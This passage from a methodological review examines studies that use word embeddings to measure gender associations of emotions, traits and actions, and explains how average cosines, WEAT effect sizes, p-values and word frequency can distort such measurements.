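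Adding up these scores gives each character a curve. In a synopsis of *Cinderella*, Ella's curve drops when her mother dies, reaches its lowest point under her stepmother and rises when she meets the prince, Kit. Kit's curve is flatter. Xu and colleagues then rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 and measured its slope wherever a male and a female character appeared together. The average upward slope was steeper for women in all three collections. They interpret this as emotional dependence on men and call it the "Cinderella complex", after Colette Dowling's book about women's fear of independence.

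The main comparison uses only upward slopes, but Xu and colleagues report in their supporting material that downward slopes were also steeper for women. Women's curves therefore both rise and fall more sharply in scenes with men. This may fit a story in which a woman's feelings depend on a man, but not the summary that men are women's way to happiness.

The rescaling alone could also produce both results. A sentence that names both characters adds the same raw amount to both curves. Suppose a scene adds 2 points to each, and her curve has a range of 10 points over the whole story while his has a range of 20. After rescaling, the scene raises her curve by 0.2 and his by 0.1. A sad scene would likewise lower hers by twice as much. Characters who appear in more sentences will tend to have curves with a wider range, and male leads do seem to get more text. The network that Xu and colleagues built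 from the words around leading characters' names has 1.32 million links for men and 0.92 million for women. Comparing stories in which both characters get equal space would help to separate dependence from this effect.

The happiness scores are rough. Across 10,000 words, they correlated at .53 with people's ratings, so they account for about 28 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Xu and colleagues chose the Google News vectors because two other sets had lower correlations, .47 and .40. Averaging many words reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For instance, because "success" and "fail" are among the defining words, a failure met calmly may score as unhappier than it is.

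They also argue that audiences reward the pattern. Films whose synopses had larger rises for women were rated slightly higher on IMDb, and those with larger rises for men were rated slightly lower. But all the variables in the analysis together, including the gender of the leading character, accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in ratings (R-squared = .016). The analysis also leaves out the film's genre and year, either of which could affect both the plot and the rating.

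### Personality traits

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether English treats men as the typical human beings. They used fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of web text, with 38 words for women and 36 for men. Thirty words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", were on average .017 closer to the men's words. Trait words were also closer to the men's words on average, with a mean gender association score of −.013 for 538 common personality traits and −.009 for a second list of 178 traits from psychological research on gender stereotypes.

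The second list contains both traits that people associate with women, such as "gentle" and "sympathetic", and traits that they associate with men, such as "arrogant" and "forceful". Bailey and colleagues compared these two groups, and did the same for verbs that earlier research had found to occur more with women ("giggle") or more with men ("kill"). They then repeated everything with GloVe vectors, after registering their plan in advance. The supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* gives these mean cosines:

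| Lexicon | fastText: women's words | fastText: men's words | GloVe: women's words | GloVe: men's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feminine traits | .14 | .14 | .16 | .17 |
| masculine traits | .13 | .15 | .13 | .16 |
| women's verbs | .11 | .11 | .15 | .17 |
| men's verbs | .09 | .11 | .12 | .15 |

In the GloVe vectors, even traits that people consider feminine are closer to the men's words than to the women's. A researcher who tested only words like "gentle" would have got a negative score and might have concluded that the web associates gentleness with men. The stereotype appears only when these traits are compared with masculine ones, which score even lower.

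Bailey and colleagues also emphasise that the women's words are closer to feminine traits than to masculine ones, while the men's words are about equally close to both. They explain this by their main idea, that if men count as people in general, words for men will appear in the same contexts as any human trait, while words for women will appear in a narrower range. WEAT showed the usual stereotypes in all these lexicons, with effect sizes between 0.57 and 0.89, but it can't reveal this asymmetry because it subtracts the men's and women's cosines from each other before it compares the lexicons.

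The same figures could also come from a perfectly symmetrical stereotype. For 145 traits from the longer list whose gender three raters agreed on, the women's words were .016 closer to feminine traits than to masculine ones, and the men's words were .003 closer to masculine traits. These differences would arise if each gender's words were .0095 closer to their own traits, and feminine traits were also .0065 closer to all gendered words, perhaps because people use them more often in personal contexts. The women's difference would then be .0095 + .0065 = .016, and the men's would be .0095 − .0065 = .003. The GloVe verbs fit this explanation somewhat better, since there the men's words were significantly closer to women's verbs than to men's verbs. If men's words simply went with every human action, they should have been equally close to both.

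The overall lean towards men's words is harder to dismiss, because Bailey and colleagues tested whether it depended on their choice of words or texts. When they shuffled the 74 gendered words between the two lists 10,000 times, differences as large as the real ones were very rare (p < .001). They also tried leaving out each word in turn, and leaving out "he", "man" and similar words that can refer to either sex, along with the corresponding women's words. The conclusion held each time, and vectors from biomedical texts gave similar results.

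To test whether frequency could explain the result, they compared the frequency ranks of the men's and women's words in the web text and found no significant difference (p = .416). This makes a large imbalance between the two lists unlikely. But a test with 74 words could miss a moderate imbalance, and this one did not cover the frequency of the traits and verbs.

Charlesworth and colleagues got the opposite result for traits. Of the 170 traits they summarised, 76 per cent were closer to the women's words. They had started with a list of 627 and kept those that occurred in at least five of their seven corpora. To avoid confusing the trait "frank" with the name Frank, they averaged each word's score with those of five synonyms.

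The traits mostly ranked as expected. "Pleasant", "affectionate", "gentle" and "shy" were among the most feminine, and "strong", "serious", "stable" and "independent" among the most masculine. The scores also correlated with people's ratings of some of these traits, at .50 for 20 traits rated by children and .72 for 23 rated by adults. But the scores of most of the 170 traits did not differ significantly from zero, and some traits were feminine in one corpus and masculine in another. "Sly" was among the most feminine traits in children's speech and among the most masculine in children's books. "Sarcastic" was near the masculine extreme in children's films and television and at the feminine extreme in those for adults. Several of these corpora have only two to seven million words, so an unusual trait may occur too rarely to produce a reliable vector, which makes the average over many traits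 more trustworthy than the score of any one trait.

Word lists can also show change over time. *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time* (Bhatia and Bhatia, 2021) used vectors for each decade of American English from the 1910s to the 1990s and three lists of traits that psychologists use to measure masculinity and femininity. It compared Euclidean distances instead of cosines. In every decade, masculine traits were closer to the men's words, relative to feminine traits. This gap shrank clearly over the century for the best-known list, the Bem Sex Role Inventory. A second list gave a weaker trend in the same direction, and the third gave no significant trend. Masculine traits hardly moved, while feminine traits moved towards the men's words only relative to the women's words. Feminine traits in the Bem list moved away from the women's words, those in the second list moved closer to both groups,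 and those in the third moved away from both.

The Bem list also contains "masculine" and "feminine", which Bailey and colleagues removed from their trait lists because they were already among the gendered words. In a list of only 26 traits, a word that refers to gender by definition can noticeably increase the gap, although it probably can't explain why the gap shrank.

### Actions

Verbs add a difficulty that traits don't have, because an action usually has someone who does it and someone or something it affects. The verb list that Bailey and colleagues used includes "protect" twice, as a men's verb when men do the protecting and as a women's verb when women are protected. "Win", "shock" and "treat" also appear on both sides, and the list's 252 entries contain only 211 different verbs. But a static embedding has only one vector for "protect", so both entries have the same cosines, which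 can't show whether a gender is associated with protecting or with being protected. Bailey and colleagues found that the verbs as a whole were .011 closer to the men's words.

In the Chinese vectors, too, verbs were on the masculine side, averaging −.022 with the sign reversed. Nouns averaged −.003 and adjectives +.064. Li and colleagues conclude that people judge men by their actions and women by their appearance. This assumes that verbs represent actions and that nouns and adjectives represent appearance. But many adjectives describe character or mood, and the most feminine word in the vocabulary was a verb, "bloom". Li and colleagues also used a separate thesaurus to group the words by meaning, which tests their conclusion more directly. Of the five groups they analysed, words for activities were the most masculine, at −.057, and words about psychology were the most feminine, at +.050.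 This supports the claim about actions but doesn't test the claim about appearance.

Xu and colleagues make a similar claim, that "men act and women appear", without using cosines. They took the five words before and after each mention of a leading character and calculated the share that were verbs. The share was higher for men in the books, the synopses and the scripts. A count like this doesn't depend on the quirks of vectors, but it can credit a character with someone else's action. In "Kit watched as Ella ran away", both verbs are within five words of both names, so each character gets credit for both actions.

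Luo, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting the Male Gaze*, avoided this by analysing grammar. They studied 79 popular novels, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, with a program that identifies who performs the action in each clause. On average, male characters were about 7 per cent more likely than female characters to perform the action (p < .001). They did use cosines to study appearance. They continued training GloVe vectors on each novel and measured whether about 1,000 appearance words, such as "dress" and "complexion", became more closely associated with female than with male characters and words. On average they did, by .176 standard deviations (p = .005).

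The measures of action and appearance were only weakly correlated across the novels (.104), so a novel in which women seldom act is not much more likely than others to focus on their looks. "Men act and women appear" may be true of these novels on average, but it combines two patterns that mostly occur separately.

Luo and colleagues also report that novels by men objectify female characters and that novels by women do not do so systematically. Their action figures fit this claim, with an average of .090 for male authors and .014 for female authors. Their appearance figures don't, because the average was .164 for the 54 novels by men and slightly higher, at .185, for the 23 by women. A few novels accounted for much of the women's average, and only the men's was significantly different from zero. But the women's group was smaller and more varied, so its non-significant result is not evidence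 that novels by women are free of the pattern.

### Where the results agree and where the words decide

The most consistent results come from comparing one lexicon with another in the same vectors. Traits that people consider feminine are more strongly associated with women's words than traits they consider masculine in web text, in American English across the twentieth century, and in the overall ranking from speech, books and films. Studies of actions mostly found them linked more strongly to men, whether they used cosines, counted verbs or analysed grammar. This agreement makes it less likely that the link is an artefact of word vectors, although the cosine studies measured association and only the grammatical study measured who performs the actions.

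Findings agree much less on which side of zero a whole lexicon falls. The two large trait studies both used fastText, yet one found traits closer to men and the other found most of them closer to women. The studies used different gendered words and different texts. Bailey and colleagues removed words such as "aunt" as too narrow, while eight of the 13 words for each gender in the study by Charlesworth and colleagues are family words, such as "mommy" and "grandpa". One study used text from the web, and the other used mostly conversation and stories. Either difference could have changed the sign, and comparing the studies can't show which one did.

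Both teams also link their results to the idea that society treats men as the default human. Bailey and colleagues argue that this puts human traits closer to men. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people describe women more often because women are the exception, which would put traits closer to women. If the same idea can explain either result, then either result is only weak evidence for it. The finding about "person" and "humanity" is better evidence because the idea predicts only one direction there.

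The choice of lexicon has a similar effect on positive words. Rozado found them closer to women with a broad vocabulary, but Bhatia and Bhatia found no significant gender difference between positive and negative personality traits, or between warm and cold ones. Those studies also used different texts and formulas. Rozado made a cleaner comparison by changing only the gendered words and keeping the same vectors and sentiment lexicon. Positive words were usually closer to the women's side with "woman" and "man", but the difference nearly disappeared with first names in most sets of vectors, possibly because news and web pages use "man" and "male" for unnamed suspects and victims, whereas a name like "John" appears in all kinds of stories.

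## Why can an average cosine similarity mislead?

The studies of emotions, traits and actions agreed more on comparisons between two lexicons than on whether a single lexicon's average was above or below zero. One reason is that an average cosine reflects how texts portray women and men, but also what all word vectors have in common, the words' topics and chance variation in training.

### A direction that all words share

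Suppose fear words have an average cosine similarity of .31 with the women's words and .29 with the men's words. Their score is the difference, +.02. If unrelated words, such as "gravel" and "Tuesday", average .27 with the women's words and .25 with the men's, they also score +.02. The fear words are closer than the unrelated words to both genders, but their score is not evidence that the texts associate fear in particular with women.

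An average cosine similarity can mislead because word vectors all contain a large common part, rather than spreading evenly in all directions. If they spread evenly, the average of all the vectors in a vocabulary would be close to zero. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the length of this average was 34 per cent of the average length of a word vector in the Google News vectors, 38 per cent in GloVe and 54 per cent in skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia.

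To see what the common part does to a score, let c be the average of all the normalised vectors in the vocabulary, and let r be what remains of a word's vector w after subtracting c. F and M are again the averages of the women's and men's vectors. Then

score(w) = w · (F − M) = c · (F − M) + r · (F − M)

The first term is the same for every word and equals the average score of the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the women's and men's words are equally close to the common direction, and training does not guarantee this. One list may be closer because its words occur more or less often than the other's. In the invented example, the first term is +.02 and accounts for the whole fear score.

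*The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) attributes the common direction in skip-gram vectors to the false pairs used in training. A real pair pulls a word vector towards a neighbour vector, and a false pair pushes it away. At the start, all dot products are near zero, so the program gives every pair a probability of about one half of being real, and each pull or push is about equally strong. With five false pairs for every real one, the pushes outweigh the pulls five to one. The word vectors therefore move to one side of the space and the neighbour vectors to the other. Training then arranges the word vectors by meaning within a narrow cone.

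Mimno and Thompson tested this by varying the number of false pairs from 1 to 15, with ten training runs for each setting. With more false pairs, the word vectors pointed more strongly in their common direction. GloVe doesn't use false pairs, and its vectors didn't form a cone. Their position relative to the average depended on word frequency, with rare words on one side and very common words on the other.

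An offset could also explain part of Bailey and colleagues' finding that words for people, traits and verbs were all closer to men's words on average. If words unrelated to people are also closer to men's words in those vectors, that part of the difference is not about people.

One remedy is to subtract the common vector from every word vector before calculating cosines. Mu and Viswanath did this and also removed the two or three directions along which the vectors varied most. The cosines then agreed better with people's similarity ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. The second step is risky for measuring gender, because some of the gender difference may lie along the removed directions. It is safer to leave the vectors as they are and subtract the average score of ordinary words from the lexicon score.

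### Associations that cancel out

A lexicon score near zero can mean that none of the words has a gender association, or that strong associations in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a lexicon of negative emotions contains "tearful" (+.10), "trembling" (+.08), "furious" (−.09) and "vengeful" (−.09), again with invented scores. The average is zero. A researcher who reports only this average would miss that the texts associate the first two words with women and the last two with men.

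A few words can also account for a lexicon's entire average score. If 18 of 20 words score zero and "motherly" and "ladylike" score +.20 each, the average is +.02. Those two words refer to women by definition, so their scores are not evidence of a stereotype. The median would be zero here, which is a reason to report it with the mean and to print the individual scores.

WEAT has the same weakness. Schröder and colleagues prove that its effect size, d, can be zero even when every target word has a gender association. For example, if each of the two target sets has scores of +.10 and −.06, their means are equal and d is 0.

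To prevent this, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024), in *The SAME Score*, average the absolute values of the projections:

SAME = (1/n) × Σ |cos(w, F − M)|

SAME is Direct Bias with c = 1, except that its axis is the average of the gender differences instead of their first principal component. It therefore also picks up random errors, to a degree that depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about .11 in 50 dimensions and .05 in 300, so a SAME score of .11 could be pure noise in 50-dimensional vectors but a substantial association in 300-dimensional ones.

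Whether cancellation is an error depends on the question. If we want to know whether a novelist's emotional vocabulary leans towards women overall, an average of zero is the right answer for the lexicon of tears and rage. But it would be wrong to conclude from that average that these emotions have no gender association.

### Opposites in the same contexts

"Happy" and "sad" get similar vectors, as do "hot" and "cold", because people use the words in each pair in similar kinds of sentences. A score for happy words may therefore mostly reflect how often texts discuss women's feelings, not which feelings women have.

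Splitting the cosine into parts makes this easier to see. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotate the vectors with independent component analysis, a statistical method, to make the dimensions easier to interpret. The cosine is then a sum with one term per dimension, and each term represents the meaning that two words share on that dimension.

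Suppose the first dimension stands for feelings and the second for pleasantness. With invented numbers, "happy" is (.96, .28) and "sad" is (.96, −.28). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is .92 − .08 = .84, because the large agreement about feelings outweighs the disagreement about pleasantness. Now let F − M be (.05, .01), so that the women's words are clearly closer to feelings and very slightly closer to pleasantness. The scores are

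happy: .96 × .05 + .28 × .01 = +.051

sad: .96 × .05 − .28 × .01 = +.045

A study that measured only happy words would conclude that women appear as happy, and one that measured only sad words would conclude that they appear as sad. The feelings term, .048, makes up most of both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes this term and leaves +.006, the part that depends on which feeling the words describe. Li and colleagues' results for Chinese vectors fit this pattern, with happiness and sadness as the two most feminine emotions.

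The same happens with real gender lists. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, compared 14 gendered words with 12 stereotypically male jobs, such as "manager" and "firefighter", and 13 stereotypically female ones, such as "nurse" and "librarian". In vectors from Reddit, the gendered words had an average cosine of about .4 with the jobs that match their gender, and about the same with the jobs that match the other gender. Their average cosine with unrelated words was only about .1. So most of the .4 does not depend on which gender a job supposedly suits. It may instead reflect that job titles, like "mother" and "boy", refer to people, while few of the unrelated words do.

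Negation creates a related problem. "She was not afraid" puts "afraid" near "she" just as "she was afraid" does, so a book that often says its heroines are not afraid could give fear words a feminine score.

### Why the effect size doesn't show the size

Suppose the two words in target set X have scores of .011 and .012, and the two in Y have .009 and .010 (invented numbers). The means differ by .002 and the standard deviation of the four scores is .00112, so WEAT's effect size is d = .002 / .00112 = 1.79. If all the scores were ten times larger, the difference in means and the standard deviation would be too, so d would still be 1.79. A d close to the maximum can therefore come from a difference too small to matter. The effect size also doesn't show that all four words are closer to the women's words than to the men's.

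The maximum is 2 because the difference between the sets also contributes to the standard deviation. The sets are equally large, so the overall mean is halfway between their means. Let h be half the distance between the two means, and v the average variance inside the sets. The total variance is h² + v, which gives

d = 2h / √(h² + v)

If every word in a set has the same score, v is zero and d is 2h / h = 2, however large or small h is. In the example, h is .001 and v is .00000025, so d is again 1.79. Cohen's d, the usual effect size in psychology, divides only by the spread within the groups, √v, so it has no upper limit. In the example, it would be .002 / .0005 = 4.

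WEAT's d is easier to interpret as (d/2)², the share of the variation in word scores that lies between the two sets. This share is 80 per cent in the example, more than 80 per cent in the career test of Caliskan and colleagues (d = 1.81), and about 40 per cent in their science test (d = 1.24). It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strongly the texts associate either set with a gender.

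Short lists also produce large effect sizes by chance. If we assign n target words to the two sets at random, the typical (root-mean-square) size of d is 2 / √(n − 1). That is .29 for 50 words, .52 for 16 and 1.15 for four. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with only two words, d is always 2 or −2. They found an effect size of 2 for "dog" and "cat" with the attributes "womanly" and "manly", although the test statistic was only .001.

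They also used single words to show how much the choice of gendered words matters. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The p-value was 0 in both cases, which means little when only two divisions are possible. The reversal is more worrying because the two pairs of attributes seem to measure the same thing, yet can produce opposite results.

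Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from this, and from an argument about word frequency, that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proofs show only that WEAT can show an association where the word counts contain none, and that with one word per set it always gives the largest possible effect. With longer lists, the same faults could also make a real association look smaller than it is.

### What the p-value covers

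WEAT's permutation test reshuffles words between the two target sets while keeping the texts, vectors and gendered words the same. A low p-value therefore means that random divisions of the same target words rarely produce such a large difference in the same vectors. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) likewise describes the test as a check on the possibility of having selected other words.

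In a corpus of 100 novels, one long book about a grieving widow might contain most of the uses of "weep", "sob", "mourn" and five other words for sorrow. All eight words will probably lean towards women. If each of them scores higher than each of eight anger words, only one of the 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 words into two groups of eight gives a difference this large, so p is below .0001. But the evidence comes from one author and one character. The difference might disappear without that book, and you can't discover this by reshuffling the words. A low p-value from 16 words therefore doesn't justify generalising to other writers, even though psychologists who get one from 100 participants can usually generalise to other people.

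The test also doesn't account for how much text each score is based on. Suppose a word occurs three times as often with "she" as with "he". This could easily be chance if the counts are 3 and 1, but not if they are 3,000 and 1,000. The vectors don't show which case applies. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore argue that vectors alone can't establish whether an association is statistically significant, and they don't provide a significance test for their own measure.

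### The Bayesian critique

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to an earlier step, in which WEAT averages each target word's cosines and then treats the averages as if they were exact observations. In an invented example, one word has cosines of .50 and .10 with "she" and "woman", and another has .31 and .29. Both average .30, and WEAT treats the two averages as equally certain, even though the first could change a great deal if the researcher added "daughter" to the list of female words.

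They illustrate the danger with a simulation of 16 target words and 16 attribute words. They drew all 256 cosine distances at random from a single normal distribution, so there was no real difference to find. They picked an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a p-value of .0086. They then repeated the simulation 10,000 times and report that about 38 per cent of the samples had an effect size at least as extreme. If that figure were right, WEAT's p-values would be useless.

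However, the 38 per cent figure can't be right. The 16 word scores in this simulation are independent draws from the same distribution. For such scores, the ordinary t-test gives a probability of slightly under 1 per cent for an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction, which agrees with the permutation test. Even a valid test flags about one in 20 random samples at the usual threshold of .05, so finding one such sample proves nothing. Averaging doesn't create false positives when all the cosines are independent.

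The objection still applies to real vectors, because their cosines are not independent. Every target word is compared with the same few gendered words, so an odd vector for "hers" shifts all the scores. The permutation test treats the gendered words as fixed, so it leaves this uncertainty out.

As an alternative, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) as a separate observation. For each gendered word, the model estimates four average distances: to the jobs that match its gender, to the jobs that match the other gender, to unrelated words such as "ballpark", and to words about human life such as "breakfast". It assumes that the averages for individual gendered words vary around an overall average:

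distance ~ Normal(average for this gendered word and type of word, σ)

average for this gendered word ~ Normal(overall average for this type, σ_type)

The model's prior for each overall average is centred around 1, with a standard deviation of .3. Fitting the model to the data narrows this to a range of plausible values. Estimates for words with little data move towards the overall average, so a few odd cosines can't produce an extreme result.

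Using two groups of control words is a clear improvement on studies that have none. For example, an earlier study of stereotypes about religions took an average cosine of about .14 as a sign of bias, but in the same vectors, 44 per cent of the cosines with unrelated words were further from zero.

When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors, they usually found no strong reason to claim a systematic bias with lists this short. For the gender lists, matching and non-matching jobs were at roughly the same distance in all three sets of vectors. Some individual gendered words did show differences in the Google News and Reddit vectors, but a few of those in Reddit went against the stereotype. They also ran the maths-and-arts test on the Reddit vectors and found no systematic difference. Caliskan and colleagues had found significant differences on this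 test, but they used GloVe and word2vec vectors, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

Part of the new uncertainty comes from the model. It has an average for each gendered word but none for each job, so it can't take into account that some jobs are close to both genders and others are far from both. With invented cosines:

| | she | he | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | .42 | .38 | +.04 |
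| rancher | .12 | .16 | −.04 |

Each job is closer to the gender that the stereotype predicts, with similarities of .42 against .38 for one job and .16 against .12 for the other. The gender association score shows this because it compares "she" and "he" for the same job. The Bayesian model instead pools .42 and .16 as matching pairs and .38 and .12 as non-matching pairs. The group averages, .29 and .25, still differ by .04, but the values within each group are .26 apart, so the difference looks like noise. A model that also had an average for each job would preserve the comparison within each job and still allow for uncertainty about the gendered words.

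The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence that stereotypes are absent, but better evidence that the differences are small compared with the variation between words. A WEAT score of 1.8 tends to obscure how small they are.

### What a sound score must satisfy

Schröder and colleagues define two properties that a score needs if researchers want to compare the amount of bias in different models. A score is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on where a model places the gendered words. It is trustworthy if it takes the value for "no bias" only when every word is equally close to both genders.

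| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| gender association score of one word | no | yes |
| WEAT effect size | yes | no |
| Direct Bias | yes | no |
| SAME | yes | yes |

A lexicon score, which they don't analyse, has neither property. Its range depends on |F − M|, as a single word's does, and opposite associations can cancel out.

Both requirements have limits. The second is so strict that practically every set of words counts as biased, because two measured cosines are almost never equal. The first guarantees only that two models share a scale, such as 0 to 1 or −2 to 2, not that the same value means the same thing in both. WEAT is comparable by this definition, but its effect sizes can still mislead, as an experiment with job titles showed. In vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, one selection of titles separated completely into stereotypically male and female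 jobs, while the two groups overlapped slightly in a larger selection. The effect size was higher for the larger selection, although its groups were less clearly separated.

Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend WEAT for detecting a bias but not for measuring its amount. They add that it can confirm a bias but can't rule one out. A high effect size with a low p-value supports one specific hypothesis, that X is relatively closer to A and Y to B. When the test finds no bias, there may still be one. Associations within a set may cancel out, or both sets may be associated with the same gender, as when maths words and arts words are equally close to men's words. The bias may also concern words that are not in the lists, or the lists may be too short to reveal it.

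### Gender information outside the gender axis

A vector can score zero on the gender axis and still contain information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, demonstrated this with two sets of vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. For the first, Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender-axis component from the Google News vectors of all words that aren't gendered by definition. The second was a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender information in a single number, which users can then delete.

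Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words according to the original axis and used a program to sort their altered vectors into two clusters. The program had no information about gender, but its clusters matched the original division for 92.5 per cent of the words in the Google News vectors and 85.6 per cent in GloVe. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9 per cent of them in the Google News vectors and 96.5 per cent in GloVe.

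Removing one direction from word vectors hardly changes the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg suggest measuring this remaining association by counting how many of a word's nearest neighbours had a masculine or feminine score in the original vectors. In the altered Google News vectors, this count still correlated at .69 with the words' original scores.

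Topics explain much of the clustering. The most feminine words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most masculine include "rookie" and "training camp". A program that separates family and fashion from sport will recover most of the gender division without using any other information about gender. This is still a problem if the program sorts job applications, because it could learn to prefer applicants who mention sport. It is less clear that the neighbours should count in a study of a stereotype in a corpus. A neighbour measure finds associations that the axis misses, but it also picks up more of the topical similarity that makes cosines hard to interpret.

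### Cosines that depend on the training

Skip-gram and GloVe fit only the dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors, so many different cosines between word vectors are possible for the same fit.

In an invented example, the word vectors are (1, 1) for "afraid", (2, 1) for "woman" and (1, 2) for "man". "Afraid" has a cosine of .95 with both, so its score is zero. We can halve the second number in every word vector and double the second number in every neighbour vector without changing any dot product between them, so the model's predictions stay the same. For example, if the neighbour vector for "dark" changes from (1, 2) to (1, 4) while "afraid" changes from (1, 1) to (1, .5), their dot product is still 3. But "afraid" now has a cosine of .98 with "woman" and .95 with "man", which gives a score of +.03. Rescaling the first number this way instead gives −.03.

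Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed this problem in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, using a simple model for recommending products. Each customer and product has a vector, and the dot product predicts what a customer will choose. Such models usually include a penalty on large numbers to prevent overfitting. If the penalty applies to the predictions, any rescaling like the one above is equally good. In one extreme case, every product has a cosine of exactly zero with every other product. If the penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, there is only one solution, apart from rotations that don't affect cosines, but its cosines still aren't guaranteed to be the best measure of similarity.

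They confirmed this with simulated data on 20,000 customers and 1,000 products in five groups, where different rescalings produced very different patterns of cosines. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar problems in larger neural networks. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) likewise argues that some transformations of word embeddings change the cosines but not the fit to the text. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats both results as cases of a general rule that stretching a space can change the angles in it without losing any information.

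Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, responds by blaming the training rather than the cosine. If the program keeps every vector at length 1 during training, it can't stretch the dimensions freely, and the cosines are meaningful. Normalising the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. The defence therefore applies to models that normalise during training, as many sentence-embedding models do, but not to standard skip-gram or GloVe vectors, which researchers normalise only afterwards.

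In practice, the problem is probably milder than the mathematics allows, because training doesn't pick a rescaling at random. Both sets of vectors start with small numbers and are updated in similar steps, which tends to keep their scales alike. Although the proofs show that the fit to the text doesn't determine the cosines, they don't show that published gender scores are arbitrary.

Training can also exaggerate an association without any rescaling. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia with the associations that the word counts predict. For 200 random words, the average strength was almost the same, .125 in the counts and .119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from .253 to .450. The association of "nurse" with women rose from .19 to 1.05, while that of "doctor", which also leaned towards women, fell from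 .14 to .06. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the average increase to indirect association. The comparison relies on estimated constants, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but errors in those constants are less likely to account for the contrast between random and stereotyped words.

### Which errors cancel

Researchers who use these scores can reply that they rarely interpret a single cosine. They use many words, subtract the men's average from the women's, and often compare two lexicons. Each step removes some errors.

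Subtracting the men's average removes whatever brings a word equally close to both genders, such as the fact that "nurse" and "rancher" both refer to people. Mu and Viswanath found that removing the common parts of the vectors improved word analogies by only 0.4 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for similarity ratings. They suggest that analogies improved less because they already involve subtraction, which had cancelled some of the common parts.

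Comparing two lexicons also removes the shared offset. If their average vectors are L₁ and L₂, the difference between their scores is (L₁ − L₂) · (F − M), and the common vector c cancels in L₁ − L₂. If the lexicons are opposites, such as happy and sad words, the comparison also removes most of the effect of talk about feelings in general. This is why the difference between the scores for feminine and masculine traits is more convincing than either score alone.

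Longer lists reduce the effect on the average of random errors in individual vectors and of any one word like "motherly". Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak accept that larger lists would make the overconfidence they criticise less damaging. But longer lists don't remove errors that all the words share. Suppose each word's score has a random error of .05 and the vocabulary has an offset of +.02 (invented numbers). With 100 independent words, the random error of the average falls to .005, but the offset is still .02. That is four times the random error, so a lexicon with no gender association of its own looks significantly feminine. Longer lists also don't correct for opposite associations that cancel out, a corpus dominated by one book or a rescaling of the vectors.

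Comparing two lexicons cancels an error only if the error affects both to the same degree, which is doubtful when one consists of common words like "happy" and the other of rare ones like "lachrymose".

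## How does word frequency create false gender associations?

"Happy" is much more common than "lachrymose", and this difference alone can give the two words different gender association scores. Word vectors reflect how often a word occurs as well as its contexts, and large collections of text usually mention men more often than women. In a 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. A common word can therefore be closer to "he" than to "she" just because it is common, even if it appears in the same contexts with both. This false association is called a frequency artefact.

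### A simple model

Suppose that one direction in a set of vectors reflects frequency, and call the distance that a word's vector extends along it the word's loading. Common words have high loadings and rare words have low or negative ones. If a word's loading is α, and the average loadings of the women's and men's lists are f and m, then

score(w) = association from contexts + α × (f − m)

With loadings of .4 for the word, .3 for the women's list and .5 for the men's list, the last term is .4 × (.3 − .5) = −.08. Chen and colleagues found scores of about this size for strongly stereotyped phrases such as "nail salon", but here the term does not reflect a stereotype. For a rare word with a loading of −.1, the term is −.1 × (.3 − .5) = +.02, so the same two lists make common words look masculine and rare words look slightly feminine.

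Subtracting the average score of ordinary words corrects an offset that all words share, but not this error, which differs from word to word. Comparing two lexicons doesn't always remove it either. If their average loadings are α₁ and α₂, the comparison contains a false difference of

(α₁ − α₂) × (f − m)

This is zero only if the average loading is the same for both lexicons or for both gendered lists. Many remedies are meant to bring one of these differences to zero.

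### Scores by frequency band

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested whether real scores follow this pattern. They grouped the words in two published sets of vectors by frequency and averaged the gender association scores in each group, using eight common male words and eight common female words. In the GloVe vectors, the average fell steadily as frequency rose. Roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned towards men, and rarer words leaned towards women. In the Google News skip-gram vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly towards men and the less frequent ones slightly towards women. Vectors they trained on Wikipedia gave broadly similar results.

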